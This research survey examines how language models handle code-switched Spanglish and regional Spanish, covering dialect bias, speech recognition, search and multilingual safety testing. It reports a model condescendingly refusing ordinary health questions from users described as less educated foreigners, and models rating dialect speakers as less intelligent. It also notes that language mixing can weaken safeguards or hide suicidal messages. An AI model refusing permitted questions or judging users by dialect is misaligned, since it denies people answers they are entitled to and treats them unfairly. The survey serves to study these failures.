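A model can answer two people's questions equally accurately but give one of them a patronizing reply. When helping an employer sort applicants, it may also rate one as less intelligent. Researchers have found that models make such distinctions based on dialect alone, most clearly with African American English. The one large study of Spanish–English mixing found that models often respond differently to mixed-language prompts, but it is much less clear how many of those differences come from prejudice. No published test appears to compare how models treat people who write in regional Spanish and those who write in standard Spanish.

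### Spanglish and Hinglish prompts

Ducel, Névéol and colleagues (2026), in *Code-switching as a Bias Indicator in LLMs*, tested whether models infer a writer's ethnicity from mixed language and then produce prejudiced text. They gave three popular models prompts in Spanglish or Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, and used matching prompts in a single language as the baseline. This produced more than 84,000 pairs of texts.

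Ducel and colleagues then sorted the pairs with a decision tree, a fixed series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. The tree relied on lists of stereotypes, resources that record word meanings, and programs that label each word's part of speech or classify a text as positive or negative. About half of the pairs differed in meaning. In a quarter, they saw potential harm to Hispanic or Indian people.

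These figures are hard to interpret because models pick words partly at random, so even two runs of the same prompt can produce stories with different meanings. Suppose a prompt about "mi vecina" (my neighbor) produces a story about a cleaner who can't pay the rent, while the English version produces one about an architect. The first story fits a stereotype, but a second run of the English prompt might have produced the cleaner too. If two runs of the same prompt differed in meaning 45% of the time, mixing languages would account for only about five of the 50 percentage points, but if they differed 5% of the time, it would account for nearly all of them.

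Chance can also create an apparent harm. Say every text has a 10% probability of containing a negative stereotype, whatever the prompt. The share of pairs in which exactly one of the two texts contains a stereotype would then be:

2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%

In half of those pairs, or 9% of the total, the stereotype would be in the text from the mixed prompt even though mixing had no effect. The 25% figure is therefore not the share of mixed prompts that lead to harm. To measure prejudice, a researcher would need to subtract the pairs in which the single-language prompt led to the worse text.

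The 25% average also combines Spanglish and Hinglish. If there were equal numbers of each, the rate for Spanglish alone could be anywhere from zero to 50%.

"Potential for harm" is also a weaker claim than harm. Researchers can use sentiment classifiers and lists of stereotypes to process 84,000 pairs, but these tools can misclassify a story. For example, a story about a woman who cleans offices to put her daughter through medical school might match a stereotype on the list and still be admiring. People's judgments are a useful check. Giskard (2026), a company that tests AI systems, collected more than 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages and found over 1,500 links between social groups and traits that appeared unusually often. It then asked a panel of people and the models themselves how harmful those links were.

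Ducel and colleagues also draw on sociological research to argue that biased text does more harm to communities that already face discrimination. Their argument is a good reason to take even a small effect seriously, but it isn't evidence of how large the effect is.

### What models infer from African American English

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) made the idea that a model might judge people by their dialect widely known. The researchers adapted an old method from linguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and describe the speakers. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard English, with no mention of race. They put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and compared the probabilities of different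 adjectives coming next.

One part of the experiment compared tweets in African American English with standard English translations that had the same meaning. The models still linked African American English more strongly with words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". They were also less likely to match its speakers with jobs that require a degree. In invented trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models chose conviction 68.7% of the time for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty over life in prison 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

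These percentages show that dialect alone can change a model's judgment of a person, though they don't predict real verdicts, because no court decides a case on one tweet. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used only positive adjectives. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model that OpenAI had not trained on people's ratings of its replies. GPT-3.5's direct statements were more favorable, but its associations with the dialect were not clearly better. A developer who checks only a model's statements about Mexican immigrants could likewise miss differences in how it treats people who write like them.

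It is uncertain whether models are biased against regional Spanish. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with errors, and concluded that a general bias against nonstandard writing couldn't explain their results. Models had apparently absorbed a prejudice against one particular group, so they wouldn't necessarily show a similar one against regional Spanish. However, people do discriminate against some Latino speech. Hofmann and colleagues cite research in which callers who sounded Chicano (Mexican American) were less likely to get appointments to see housing in mostly white areas. The text that models learn from probably contains prejudice of that kind.

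The stereotypes were also stronger when a text contained more features of African American English. If the same holds for Spanish, a message full of words like "aseguranza" and "biles" would prompt stronger stereotypes than one whose only regional word is "manejar".

### What later studies found

Newer models still show the bias, at least in some tests. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, gave 2,019 pairs of tweets to Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The researchers ran every rating five times and kept the most common score, which reduces the effect of chance differences between runs.

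The models gave African American English worse ratings on traits such as intelligence, politeness and articulation. The gap was larger when a prompt included both versions of a tweet, although other Llama variants did not consistently follow this pattern. Showing the versions together draws attention to the dialect, since little else differs. The larger gap is a realistic worry when a model ranks job applicants or scholarship essays. A chatbot answering a question about Medicaid receives only one person's writing, so the smaller gap is more relevant there.

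Naming the dialect in the prompt made the ratings even worse. Hofmann and colleagues' models, by contrast, were most positive when race was explicit. But Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, while Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect of a tweet and asked about the tweet. Both results could hold, because a model could easily have learned to praise the group and still mark down the way its members write.

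Research on other dialects and tasks has had mixed results. According to Kondapally and colleagues, one study found that models attach more negative traits to certain German dialects than to standard German. Another tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with informal messages by native speakers of ten varieties of English, and found that the models gave worse replies to some varieties, partly because they understood them less well. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) reports that a study of recommendations for universities and places to live found no significant difference between African American and standard English. Dialect seems to matter most when a task involves judging the writer, which an ordinary question about renewing a license doesn't.

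### Users described as foreign and less educated

A chatbot can also learn about users from what they tell it. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) examines this in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. These models were already old when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology publicized the research in February 2026 (MIT News, *Study*, 2026).

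Poole-Dayan and colleagues placed a short self-description before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 817 came from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of school science questions. In one description, Alexei says he "come from small village in Russia" and that his English is "not fancy". For the baseline, they asked the same questions with no description.

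In one experiment, they used pairs of descriptions with nearly the same wording and hobbies but different levels of schooling. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| User described as | GPT-4, TruthfulQA | GPT-4, SciQ | Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | Llama 3 8B, SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 81.0 | 96.2 | 78.2 | 95.6 | 44.1 | 88.7 |
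| American, more educated | 79.9 | 95.4 | 76.5 | 94.1 | 48.5 | 67.4 |
| Iranian, more educated | 80.4 | 96.0 | 77.4 | 94.8 | 48.4 | 77.0 |
| American, less educated | 79.1 | 96.2 | 74.1 | 91.7 | 45.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, less educated | 80.2 | 95.4 | 66.2 | 69.3 | 50.1 | 66.0 |

Claude's score on science questions was 25 points lower for the less educated Iranian than for the more educated one. For the two Americans, the difference was about two points. GPT-4's scores hardly changed. Llama's science score fell sharply with every user description, including the educated American, so it may simply have had trouble with the extra text. But it did better on TruthfulQA with every description than with none.

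The paper's results are more mixed than MIT News's report of significant drops "across all three models and both datasets" for less educated users and non-native speakers. In the main experiment, GPT-4's losses on SciQ for less educated users were too small to be statistically significant. With a different set of user descriptions, GPT-4 lost two or three points on SciQ for every less educated user, American or foreign. Claude's score also depended on the exact description. It got about 80% on SciQ for two other less educated Iranians, compared with 69% in the table.

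Claude was also the only model that refused more often, declining to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when the user wasn't described. Neither trait had much effect alone, with refusal rates of 3.8% for educated foreigners and 3.0% for less educated Americans. GPT-4 and Llama refused less than 2% of questions from every group.

Some refusals withheld ordinary health information. When a user from a Russian village asked on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude declined and suggested talking about something closer to the user's interests, such as fishing, though it answered the same question correctly for other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. If the 43.7% rate also held for the less educated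 foreigners alone, about 5% of their questions got such a refusal.

Part of this may have happened because Claude took the description of the user as a character to play. Some of its replies began with a stage direction to speak in broken English and then continued in the first person: "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." This doesn't explain the replies that addressed the user directly, such as one that called a question "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Both kinds of reply would insult a user, but they would need different fixes.

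We can learn little about dialect from this experiment, because the questions were always in standard English. Only some of the descriptions imitated a non-native speaker, in a way that Poole-Dayan and colleagues admit is a caricature. They compared the United States, Iran and China, but no Spanish-speaking country. Also, few people introduce themselves the way Alexei does before asking a question. The closest everyday case is a chatbot that can store details from earlier conversations, such as that a user left school at 12 in Guatemala.

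### Conversations with real users

Kearney and colleagues avoided caricature by using 8,011 real chats between 1,396 people and various models. They tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B by giving them each full chat, followed by new questions about health, law, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts. The questions had the same wording for everyone, and the right answers didn't depend on who was asking.

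For yes-or-no questions, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to "yes" instead of a single reply. That removes the run-to-run noise that complicates the Spanglish study. The two models gave slightly different answers to people of different ethnicities:

- Both recommended lower starting salaries to non-White users, a category that includes Hispanic users here, than to White users with the same qualifications. The largest average difference for any group was just over $400.
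- Both tended to advise non-White users more often to seek medical attention for the same symptoms.
- Both gave Hispanic users more politically liberal answers to factual questions than they gave White users.
- On eligibility for benefits, the most consistent differences were between men and other users, not between ethnic groups.

More frequent advice to see a doctor isn't obviously worse treatment. It could save one uninsured person's life and cost another an unnecessary bill.

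Kearney and colleagues also report that some groups got significantly different answers to more than half the questions in certain subjects, though the results for Hispanic users varied by model and subject. Each question was tested in thousands of conversations, so even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The researchers also chose the health and law questions on which the models' answers were least certain, and those answers are the easiest to sway. Answers would probably vary less on questions with a clear answer.

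The experiment also can't separate how people wrote from what they wrote about. Some users may have mentioned their ethnicity. Many of the chats were about the user's values or a controversial subject, so a model may have given liberal answers in response to opinions the user had just expressed. The salary results are harder to explain that way, but they could still be due to users' topics rather than their dialect.

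### Refusals and missed signs of distress

Regional Spanish can trigger false refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests, because a word that is ordinary in one country may be vulgar in another. "¿Dónde cojo el bus para la clínica?" is a normal way to ask where to catch the bus to the clinic in Colombia or the Caribbean, but in Mexico the verb "coger" is vulgar slang for having sex. A capable model would very probably understand the question, but a simple filter that looks for forbidden words might block it.

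No published study appears to have measured how often models wrongly refuse harmless questions in regional Spanish or in mixed Spanish and English. The closest research is on prompt wording in general. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) gave models personas and varied how strictly the prompt required an answer. When the prompt allowed the model not to answer, Llama 3 8B refused 55% of the time on a task about offensive language, and Gemma 2 9B refused 40% of the time. On an inference task, the prompt's wording made little or no difference.

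These were small, older models, and models are likely to refuse when asked to judge offensive language. But the result is relevant to Poole-Dayan and colleagues' figures. Their prompt told the models to pick one of the answer choices, which real users rarely do, so the figures may understate how often Claude would refuse in an open conversation.

Robles, Bernal and colleagues (2025), in *SESGO*, found that methods for reducing bias in English did not transfer well to Spanish, so developers can't assume they will work in both languages. They tested models with Spanish questions that drew on Latin American sayings and stereotypes but didn't give enough information to choose between two people. The pattern of bias stayed largely the same when they changed how randomly the models picked words, so chance alone doesn't explain it. The test measures what models assume about the people described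 in a question, not how they treat the person asking it.

Mixing languages can also cause the opposite failure, in which a model misses something serious. *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models* (Jamil and Rafi, 2026) tested seven models on messages with the same intent in English, in mixed English and Urdu, and in Urdu written with the Latin alphabet. The messages expressed distress, suicidal thoughts, threats or emotional manipulation. The models detected the danger less reliably in the mixed and Urdu messages than in the English ones. They did worst with passive suicidal thoughts, meaning a wish to be dead without a plan to act on it. Models with more training in following instructions or in reasoning did better.

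Someone might write "a veces siento que my family would be better off sin mí" (sometimes I feel that my family would be better off without me). In KFF's poll, about one in five Hispanic adults had asked AI about mental health, so chatbots must receive messages like this. Models would probably do better with this sentence than with the Urdu ones, because Spanish has a standard spelling and far more text online. But Jamil and Rafi didn't test Spanish, and overlooking such a message could do more harm than a patronizing tone.

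Mixing languages can also weaken a model's safeguards against people who deliberately seek harmful output.

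## At which step of the system do the errors arise?

Errors in answering a spoken question can arise at several steps. A woman in Orlando might ask her phone, "¿Qué papeles necesito para renovar mi driver's license si tengo green card?" (What papers do I need to renew my driver's license if I have a green card?). A speech recognition program converts the sound to text, usually identifying the language as well. A language model then reads the text, may search the web, and writes a reply based on its training and any search results. The question doesn't mention Florida, so the system also has to infer which state she means. Typing the question avoids only the speech recognition errors.

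### Turning speech into text

Researchers usually score speech recognition by its word error rate. They add up the wrong words (*S*), missing words (*D*) and extra words (*I*), and divide by the number of words the person said (*N*):

Word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

The question above has 12 words. If the program writes "papel es" for "papeles", one word is wrong and one is extra, so the rate is 2/12, or 17%. If it writes "gran carta" (big letter) for "green card", two words are wrong, so the rate is again 17%. A language model could easily repair "papel es", but "gran carta" removes the woman's immigration status from the question, and that status affects the documents she needs.

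*CoSE-E* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured both speech recognition errors and their effect on a language model's answers. The test includes 259 requests in mixed Spanish and English about office matters such as payroll and password resets. GPT-5 wrote the requests, a text-to-speech program read them aloud, and linguists checked the results. The researchers counted the wrong words in the speech recognition program's transcripts. They then had a language model answer three questions about each request, once from the correct text and once from the transcript. The last column shows how often the two answers differed in substance.

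| System | Word error rate | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe V2 | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.5-Pro | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 4.2% | 8.8% |
| Voxtral Small | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Parakeet | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Whisper Large V3 Turbo | 16.1% | 7.3% |

The requests average about 25 words, so the best system made roughly one error in every two requests. Qwen3-Omni and Nova-3 had the same word error rate, but Nova-3's transcripts changed three times as many answers. The effect on the answer depends a lot on which words a system gets wrong. Across all five language pairs in the test, when mixing languages introduced an error in a detail such as an ID number or email address (an immigration case number would be another example), the answers got worse about 40% of the time, compared with about 5% when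 it introduced no such error.

An earlier account of the same test, Hugging Face's *Can Voice Agents Handle Bilingual Customers?* (2026), reports that most errors were in the English words, for every system and language pair. This is a problem for speakers who use English to name what they are asking about. But the English words in these requests may also have been harder, such as technical terms, so the switch of language may not be the cause.

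To measure the harm from mixing languages, Gupta and colleagues also had the systems transcribe the same requests entirely in English and entirely in the other language. Leaving out Whisper, mixing significantly raised the word error rate in 39 of 62 comparisons, but it made changed answers significantly more common in only 15%. Even the rise in wrong words may be overstated, because the researchers told the systems which language to expect in the single-language recordings but not in the mixed ones. According to Hugging Face, mixing nearly always did less harm when compared with the other language than with English, so someone who would otherwise speak only Spanish loses less by mixing than someone who could have asked in English.

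These error rates are probably close to a best case. The recordings have no background noise or hesitations, and ElevenLabs made both the voices and Scribe V2, the system with the fewest wrong words. The sentences are partly realistic. They all insert English words into Spanish grammar, a pattern that *Measuring Entrainment in Spontaneous Code-switched Speech* (2023) found in 72% of the mixed utterances in 39 conversations from the Miami corpus. But the language changes almost seven times per request, far more often than in ordinary conversation.

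Error rates are much higher on real recordings. Kellert, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate WER*, tested six systems on three and a half hours of online Spanish lessons in which teachers and students used both languages. Word error rates ranged from 15.6% for Meta's Muse Voice Transcribe to 36.0% for Zoom's automatic captions. They were highest for the students, who were native English speakers. For the instructors and tutors alone, the range was 12.8% to 29.0%, so even the best system made about one error for every eight words. Error rates were also higher on turns that mixed languages than on turns in Spanish only.

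A lesson over Zoom is harder to transcribe than one question spoken into a phone, because people interrupt each other and use different microphones. The students also spoke Spanish with an English accent, while most immigrants speak English with a Spanish accent. The result for the woman in Orlando probably falls between those of the two studies, but neither study narrows it down much.

One system, MOSS, apparently made errors on the lessons partly because it had too little training on this particular kind of talk, not just on Spanish and English together. When Kellert and colleagues trained it on 15.6 hours of similar lessons, its error rate fell from 26.5% to 16.4%. Adding larger collections of other bilingual conversations and learners' speech didn't lower it further. However, when no student appeared in both the training and the test recordings, the gain was only about three points, so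 some of the larger drop may have come from testing MOSS on voices it had been trained on.

Transcription errors also vary with regional accent. *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System* (Jimenez and Kern, 2026) compared YouTube's captions for seven Latin American varieties and found word error rates from 16% for Puerto Rican women to 24% for Argentine speakers. Models did relatively poorly on Puerto Rican vocabulary in Kawasaki's test, so a system can transcribe a group's speech comparatively well even when models do worse on its vocabulary. The Puerto Rican volunteers recorded in New York, San Francisco and London, which brings them closer to US Spanish than most test speakers. But they mainly read from a script, and people who drop the final "s" in conversation may pronounce it when reading aloud.

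Little other research is available to settle this question. Deepgram, which makes Nova-3, cites a 2025 review of 127 papers on speech recognition, of which about 70 dealt with mixed Mandarin and English and only three with mixed Spanish and English.

Voice can also reduce reliability in ways that a transcript doesn't capture. *τ-Voice* tested assistants that listen and speak in real time on 278 customer-service tasks. With background noise and varied accents, the assistants kept only 30–45% of the ability systems showed in text. The tasks didn't involve Spanish, and the figure doesn't separate mishearing from other mistakes, but it is a good reason not to assume that results for typed questions hold for spoken ones.

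### When a program has to pick one language

Many speech recognition programs assign a recording one language and use that label to guide the transcript. No single label fits "renovar mi driver's license". A program may transcribe "driver's license" as similar-sounding Spanish words if it labels the recording Spanish, or "renovar" as similar-sounding English words if it labels it English.

Whisper, a widely used open model from OpenAI, makes a different kind of error. When Gupta and colleagues didn't specify a language, it identified one and translated the rest of the speech into English. A translation can keep the meaning while replacing nearly every Spanish word, which explains why Whisper had by far the most wrong words in their test but changed fewer answers than Nova-3.

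Translating the question into English can still harm the user, because the chatbot may well reply in English, which she might not read well. Translation can also remove a useful clue. For example, "tengo parole" points to immigration, but its translation, "I'm on parole", is more ambiguous.

Whisper doesn't always fail like this. For *CS-FLEURS*, Yan, Hamed and colleagues (2025) recorded bilingual people reading mixed sentences aloud and tested a larger version of Whisper on the recordings. On average, it got 7.3% of characters wrong for seven languages that share an alphabet with English, including Spanish, and 32.3% wrong for seven others, such as Hindi and Korean. As expected, it was also better at translating mixed speech into English than speech in one language, since part of each mixed sentence was already in English. The average scores were 47 and 30 on a measure of overlap with a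 correct translation.

A program that could recognize mixing would avoid the problem, but building one is hard. In *CS-YODAS*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language detector with separate labels for mixtures such as "French and English". The only mixed speech in its training data was in computer-generated voices. It chose the right label for 99.7% of new recordings with the same kind of voices, but for 0% of recordings of real people reading mixed sentences, in all six language pairs tested. After the researchers added natural mixed speech from YouTube to the training data, accuracy rose to 51% for French and 19% for Hindi but stayed at or near zero for the other four. None of the six pairs included Spanish. Success with artificial voices may not carry over to real ones, which is also a reason for caution about Gupta and colleagues' test.

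### What the training text contains

Developers also use language detectors to choose training material. According to Yan and colleagues, each recording in large speech collections has a single language label, and the collections' builders typically try to exclude mixed speech. A system can therefore have trouble with language mixing partly because an earlier program removed examples of it from the training material.

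Those examples are hard to recover. When the researchers used a language model to search YouTube transcripts for mixed passages, human checkers found that only 18% of a sample of the results really were mixed. Many of the rest contained transcription errors, names, or words that look alike in both languages. Spanish and English share many such words, including "hospital" and "doctor", so a search for mixed Spanish and English would probably have the same problem. The mixed passages were also less common in videos about law, government and health than in videos about games and technology. So even a developer who keeps all the mixed speech on YouTube may end up with few examples like the woman's question.

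Filters for written text could do similar damage. Developers commonly keep a web page only if a detector identifies its language with high confidence, and a forum post that mixes Spanish and English may not pass. There appears to be no published count of how much Spanish–English text developers lose this way, so any estimate of the effect's size would be a guess.

The makeup of the remaining Spanish text also matters. A model learns what "aplicar" means from the sentences in which the word appears. If nearly all of them use it in its traditional sense, the model will need more context to interpret it as applying for a benefit. *It's the same but not the same* (2025), Mayor-Rocher and colleagues' test of seven varieties of Spanish, suggests that training data may explain why models did best on the Spanish of Spain. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't examine any training data. Chile's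 results in Kawasaki's test showed that the quantity of text can't be the whole explanation.

US Spanish is especially hard to count because most American sites have addresses ending in ".com" or ".org", as do many sites elsewhere. A researcher can treat pages with addresses ending in ".mx" as Mexican and those ending in ".es" as from Spain, but a count based on addresses would miss most of the Spanish that people in the United States write. Much of what it did find would be official translations on ".gov" sites, which don't reflect how the users write. Developers of leading models also rarely publish a breakdown of their training text by country. Training data is thus one of the hardest causes to test from outside, though it is a likely cause of many problems in this chain.

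### Inside the model

A model converts a question into long lists of numbers and recalculates them in a series of steps called layers. Park and colleagues used these numbers to test whether a model processes a mixed-language question more like its English version or more like its version in the other language. They call this language anchoring.

For each version of a question, they averaged the numbers across its words. They then compared the averages using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. The difference between two similarities gives the anchor bias:

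Anchor bias = similarity to the English version − similarity to the other version

If a mixed question has a similarity of 0.90 to its English version and 0.94 to its Spanish one, its anchor bias is 0.90 − 0.94 = −0.04, so it is slightly closer to Spanish. The difference is larger than it looks because even unrelated questions had average similarities of between 0.79 and 0.98, depending on the model. Park and colleagues therefore rescaled the results so that unrelated questions score 0 and identical ones score 1. If unrelated questions have a similarity of 0.80, the bias becomes −0.04 / (1 − 0.80) = −0.20.

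Across ten models and nine languages, questions with English grammar had an average bias of +0.25, and those with the other language's grammar had an average of −0.32. Some of the gap came from the share of English words, which also differed between the two kinds of question. When the researchers compared questions with similar shares, the gap narrowed but didn't disappear.

Questions that were closer to the other language also lost more accuracy compared with English. Across combinations of model and type of mixing, anchor bias had a moderate correlation (0.485) with change in score. Anchoring would account for about a quarter of the variation in the losses (0.485² ≈ 0.24). Because the correlation is between averages, it can't be used to predict whether a model will get a particular question wrong.

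The Spanish results fit the theory less well. This table gives the anchor bias and score for each type of mixing, averaged over the models:

| Type of Spanish–English mixing | Anchor bias | Score |
|---|---|---|
| English grammar | +0.21 | 15.8 |
| Random words switched | −0.58 | 16.7 |
| Selected words switched | −0.78 | 16.5 |
| Spanish grammar | −1.22 | 12.2 |

Questions with Spanish grammar were the closest to Spanish and had the lowest score, as the theory predicts. But questions in which random or selected words were switched were also on the Spanish side, and they scored slightly higher than those on the English side. With only 80 questions of each type, differences of about a point could be chance.

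Park and colleagues also tried to change the anchoring directly. As a model processed a mixed question, they shifted its numbers for the non-English words toward those for the English words. If anchoring causes errors, this should raise scores. The average across the nine languages rose from 8.8 to 9.7, but the Spanish score rose only from 10.4 to 10.6. The three languages that use the Latin alphabet (Spanish, French and Toba Batak) gained the least, perhaps because the method first has to sort the words by language, which is harder when they share an alphabet. Anchoring may also matter less for Spanish. The study describes what happens inside a model but provides only weak evidence that anchoring causes wrong answers in Spanish.

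### Finding the right page

A chatbot that searches the web depends on the pages it finds. The simplest search looks for shared words, so "licencia" doesn't match a page that has only "license". Newer search models convert the question and every page into lists of numbers and pick the pages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A model trained on several languages can place "licencia" near "license", but one trained mainly on English may not.

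*Code-Switching Information Retrieval* scored search models on how near the top of the results they put relevant documents. If only one document is relevant, its rank determines the score:

Score = 100 / log₂(rank + 1)

The questions came from five existing English search tests, and a language model inserted Spanish into them. The score is 100 if the right document comes first, 63 if it comes second, 50 if it comes third and zero if it comes below tenth.

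| Search model | English questions | With Spanish inserted | Loss in search | Average loss over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-v2 (mainly English) | 51.8 | 41.5 | 10.3 | 10.9 |
| Arctic-Embed-m-v2.0 | 64.2 | 61.6 | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 73.7 | 69.8 | 3.9 | 6.6 |

The average losses mentioned earlier, about 5 points for Arctic and 10 for e5, cover seven types of task, including judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. On search alone, Arctic lost less than three points. Its average is worse mainly because its score fell by 24 points on a task that involved reordering similar questions from a technical help forum. All three models did about as badly on that task when the inserted language was Japanese or German, so the cause may be how the researchers set up the task rather than the use of Spanish.

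Unfamiliar words explain part of the problem. Adding Chinese or Japanese words to e5's vocabulary recovered 69% of the loss with Chinese and 41% of the loss with Japanese. The researchers didn't try this with Spanish.

The woman in Orlando would add English to a Spanish question, the reverse of how these questions were made. The closest comparison is a smaller experiment in which a language model added English to Chinese questions and three search models looked for the answers in Chinese documents. Scores fell by 4.6 to 7.9 points. A Spanish speaker who searches Spanish pages might see a similar loss, or a smaller one, since Spanish and English share an alphabet and many words. But the most detailed page about Florida licenses may well be in English, and then the words "driver's license" could help the search. The study didn't test that combination.

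It also tested search models on their own. In many chatbots, the language model writes its own search query instead of passing on the user's words. If it turns the woman's question into "Florida driver license renewal documents permanent resident", the search model receives only English. These losses are therefore most relevant to simpler systems, such as a search box on a clinic's or county's website.

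### Guessing the country

The woman asks in Spanish and doesn't say where she lives. Most Spanish text about renewing a license is presumably about Spain or Latin America, so a model trained on it is more likely to give an answer about one of those places, unless something else points to the United States.

Some invented numbers show how the clues combine. Suppose one in 20 Spanish passages about renewing a license concerns the United States, which makes the odds 1 to 19. Suppose also that the English words "driver's license" are 40 times as common in those passages as in the other 19. The odds then become:

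(1 / 19) × 40 = 40 / 19

That is a probability of about 68% (40 out of 59), up from 5%. A model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but training it to predict the next word pushes it toward similar results. With these numbers, it would probably answer a question entirely in Spanish with information about another country, and the mixed one with information about the United States. The term "green card" should make an answer about the United States even more likely.

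Other parts of the system can supply the user's location or introduce a wrong one. An app may pass on the user's city, which should be enough if the model uses it. A search engine may infer the location from the language and return a page from Mexico City's government. The model might then base its answer on that page, even if it would otherwise have assumed the user was in Florida.

The best evidence that models guess this way is still the 2024 Arizona test, in which Llama 3 answered a Spanish question by describing Mexican elections. That test changed the language of the question but didn't compare versions with and without a stated location. In its 2026 test, ISD gave the models the state every time. The English–Arabic study of privacy law varied the language and the country separately, but its questions were about particular laws, so the models didn't have to guess the country.

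To isolate how a question's language affects which country a model assumes, a test would have to ask the same question in Spanish and English, with and without a place name. No published test appears to do this for Spanish speakers in the United States, so it is unclear how often current models still guess the wrong country, or whether an English term such as "driver's license" prevents the error.

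### Which steps have the strongest evidence?

The evidence of errors is strongest for speech recognition. Researchers have measured errors directly in both regional Spanish and mixed Spanish–English speech, and even the best system made many errors on real recordings. The evidence is next strongest for search. All three search models tested lost accuracy when the questions included Spanish, but the comparison was with English questions, and a chatbot may rewrite a question before searching.

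Language detection ranks third. Whisper's tendency to translate mixed speech is well documented for Spanish, but the other systems in that test didn't do this, and the study in which language detectors failed on real voices didn't include Spanish. The evidence that models guess the wrong country is direct, but it consists of a few answers from models that developers have since replaced. There is more data on language anchoring, but it predicts scores poorly in Spanish, and changing it hardly helped. Training data ranks last because nobody outside the companies can check most of what the leading models were trained on.

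The ranking would change if it were based on potential harm. Speech recognition errors don't affect people who type, and a good model can correct many of them. A wrong guess about the country can make an entire answer useless, even if the rest of the system works well.

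## Whose Spanish do safety tests include?

The best-documented public safety tests cover either Spanish as a single language or no Spanish at all. None appears to test the Spanish that immigrants write in the United States, or sentences that mix it with English. How much this matters is unclear. Older models were safer in Spanish than in many other languages, but no published study seems to compare safety in standard and US Spanish.

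A safety test checks whether a model produces harmful text and whether it refuses harmless requests. Some tests use a fixed list of prompts. In others, called red-teaming, people try anything they think might make the model misbehave. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards.

### What developers report

Developers describe their safety tests in system cards. The safeguards chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, covers harmful requests, harmless requests that the model should answer, child safety, self-harm, eating disorders, bias and elections. The tests of "multilingual performance" are in a later chapter on capabilities and consist of two exams: GMMLU, a version of MMLU in many languages, and MILU, which covers languages of India.

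The headings in the safeguards chapter name kinds of harm but not the languages of the prompts. The multilingual exams can't substitute for that information, because a model could pass a biology exam in Spanish and still overlook a suicidal message in Spanish. Anthropic warns in the card that "Output quality varies by language."

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that the model responds more safely to unsafe requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. This overall gain could come mostly from English, so Spanish speakers would need to see the Spanish results to know whether it applies to them.

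*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examined how often developers report safety work in several languages. It covered 24 models that had published reports and ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. Twenty of the 24 supported many languages, but only five reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming. Other developers may have done such work without publishing it. Meta's report on Llama 3 gave red-teaming results for eight languages, including Spanish, but a result for "Spanish" doesn't show which country's Spanish the testers wrote.

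### An international exercise without Spanish

Government institutes that test AI have also worked together on safety across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise with participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The institutes had fluent speakers of all ten, and Spanish may be missing because no Spanish-speaking country is listed as a participant, although Spain belongs to the EU.

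Of the 699 prompts, 400 came from version 1.0 of AILuminate, a safety test by the industry consortium MLCommons. These were in English and dealt with privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes translated them, along with 251 jailbreak attempts and 48 prompts about private or sensitive information from a Japanese collection.

On average, human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally within 10–15% of those in English. On privacy, however, English scored about eight points below the highest-scoring language for one model and about 14 points below it for the other.

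The Cantonese part is the closest parallel to US Spanish. The Canadian team translated the prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese and judged the answers as if the users were Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts were no longer harmful requests in that setting. One was about copying T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land", whose Canadian copyright expired in 2016, so models had no reason to refuse.

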